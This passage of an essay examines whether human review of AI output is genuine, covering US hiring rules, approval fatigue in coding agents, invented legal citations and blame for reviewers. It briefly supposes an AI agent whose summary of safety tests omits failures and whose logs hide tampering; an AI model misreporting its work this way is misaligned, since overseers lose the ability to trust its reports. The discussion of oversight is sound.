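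The law also has a gap for model-assisted analysis, because the text published by the Colorado General Assembly exempts tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, draft or present information for human review. A summary can determine a decision without containing a score or recommendation. For example, the agent's summary of 200 safety tests could do so by leaving out two failures.

### Evidence that a deferring reviewer can supply

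California's rules, which also take effect in January 2027, apply only when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Because adequate review takes a system outside the rules, businesses have a strong reason to document that review.

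Guidance for US federal agencies puts more weight on reasons. OPM, the government's personnel office, says in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a use of AI from stricter rules. The use is generally exempt if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the work, because the decision then has its own justification. This comes close to requiring that the conclusion be the reviewer's own. An official whom the AI persuaded with false data could meet the requirement to evaluate the logic, but not the requirement to review the data.

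Nearly all the evidence these regimes accept is compatible with deference:

| Evidence | Where it counts | How a reviewer who defers can still supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time for the case | Colorado, and possibly expert evidence under the AI Act | She spends the time reading the AI's own argument |
| Authority to disagree | Colorado, California, the AI Act and GDPR guidelines | Her job description grants it, and she never uses it |
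| Training or expertise | Colorado, California, the AI Act and GDPR guidelines | She has the qualification but doesn't apply it to this case |
| Other material consulted | Colorado, California, GDPR guidelines and OPM | She reads it after the AI's verdict, looking for support |
| Decisions against the output | Colorado | She overrules the AI in a few cases where little is at stake |
| A judgment recorded first | One of Colorado's August proposals | She enters a quick guess and drops it once she sees the output |

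Suppose a recruiter sees that an AI has scored an applicant 42 out of 100. She spends 15 minutes on his CV, notices a two-year gap in employment and rejects him. If the score had been 91, she would have read the same gap as a career break and invited him to an interview. The score therefore decided the outcome, even though she had time, authority and expertise, and her file would probably satisfy Colorado's rules.

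The requirements still do some good, because they make it hard to defend giving a reviewer 30 seconds per case and no power to disagree, conditions that make a genuine review impossible. To find out whether the recruiter with the 15 minutes is giving a genuine review, her employer would need to know how her decisions change when the score does. The rules described here don't require employers to test this, but hers could do so without affecting any real applicant, by giving its recruiters old applications with randomly assigned scores and comparing their decisions.

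### What approval records show

Many coding agents ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file, which produces a large record of human approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. The company takes this as a sign that review can become habitual, though it adds that most are probably for safe, routine commands.

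The 97% approval rate could result from very different kinds of review. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. Users who approve 97% refuse 300, and these could include all 100 dangerous ones. If users refuse at random, the 300 include about 3 dangerous ones. Distinguishing these cases requires checking which requests users refused.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the likely cause. People who have to click "approve" all day develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

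Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study published in February 2026, new users let an AI agent run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The figure was above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

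Experienced users may have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, which could be better oversight than clicking through a hundred routine requests. The figures don't establish this, because people also interrupt an agent when they change their minds or want to add an instruction. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from users gradually setting the product up the way they like it.

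Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans, replacing most approval requests with automated safety checks. It reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. However, Anthropic sells the product and benefits when people use it for longer, and it may not be difficult to outperform reviewers who approve out of habit. Still, if the manual approvals carried little information, removing them stops people from mistaking them for evidence of review. An employer that used to count approval clicks as human oversight would then have to decide which actions need a real check.

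### Who answered for invented sources

Invented sources are clearer evidence of a missing review than most errors are. Anyone who looks up a court case that doesn't exist will find that out within minutes, so a signature on a document that cites several such cases shows that the signer didn't check the citations.

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injured knee. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research and cited six non-existent court decisions in a filing. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without looking up the decisions. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes.

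In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel jointly fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The lawyers had made things worse by standing by the decisions they cited after the court questioned them. LoDuca had trusted a colleague of many years, which is common in law firms, but by signing he certified to the court that he had made a reasonable inquiry.

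When a consultancy's report contains a mistake, the firm may answer for it instead of a named reviewer. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 after a university researcher found that its report for the government cited publications that did not exist. The report also misquoted a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used an AI model for part of the work.

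Cases like these could give a misleading picture of how reviewers fail, because it is unusually easy to prove that a source was invented. A lawyer who confirms that every citation exists but adopts the AI's argument without weighing it will never appear in such a ruling. The penalties are useful because they will teach people to check citations, but they give reviewers little reason to question an exclusion rule.

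### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failures, even with little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the blamed operator protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had shaped their task.

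The analyst could end up in the same position. She has a few days to review work that took the agent thousands of steps, and she may see only the records it saved. If the system turns out to be dangerous, she could be blamed because her name is on the report. Her signature would protect her employer, which can say that a human approved the release, and the agent's developer, which can say that the customer agreed to check the output.

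The usual reply is that liability gives reviewers a reason to check. If nobody could blame the analyst, she would have less to lose by signing an analysis she hadn't checked. LoDuca's case supports this, since he could have found the problem with a few searches, and other lawyers now know what can happen if they skip them.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether accountability reduces automation errors. Holding professional pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But in a later experiment with students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found fewer such errors among those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Students accountable for other things, such as their speed, didn't improve in the same way. Telling signers exactly what they have to get right may therefore work better than a vague warning that they are responsible.

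Liability also encourages checking only if a check can find the mistake. Suppose 5% of release reports wrongly call a system safe, every one of these mistakes is eventually discovered, and a full check takes the analyst three days. With the raw logs, she would catch 80% of the wrong reports, so checking would save her from blame on 4% of all reports. The check is worthwhile for her if being blamed would be worse than losing 75 days of work (3 / 0.04). If she has only the agent's summary and would catch 10% of the wrong reports, being blamed would have to be worse than losing 600 days (3 / 0.005).

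An employer makes checking far more worthwhile by giving a reviewer the logs than by doubling the penalty. A very harsh penalty would also encourage her to refuse every report she can't check, including the sound ones. That may be the right result for a dangerous system, but her employer should then expect refusals and not pressure her to sign.

A fair rule would hold her responsible for what she could have found with the time and access she had. If she had the 40 logs for three days and opened none of them, she deserves the blame for missing tampering she would have recognised. If her manager gave her two hours and a summary, the manager deserves most of the blame. The laws already partly reflect this, since the AI Act makes the deployer responsible for giving overseers authority and support, and Colorado requires the employer, not the recruiter, to prove that the review took place.
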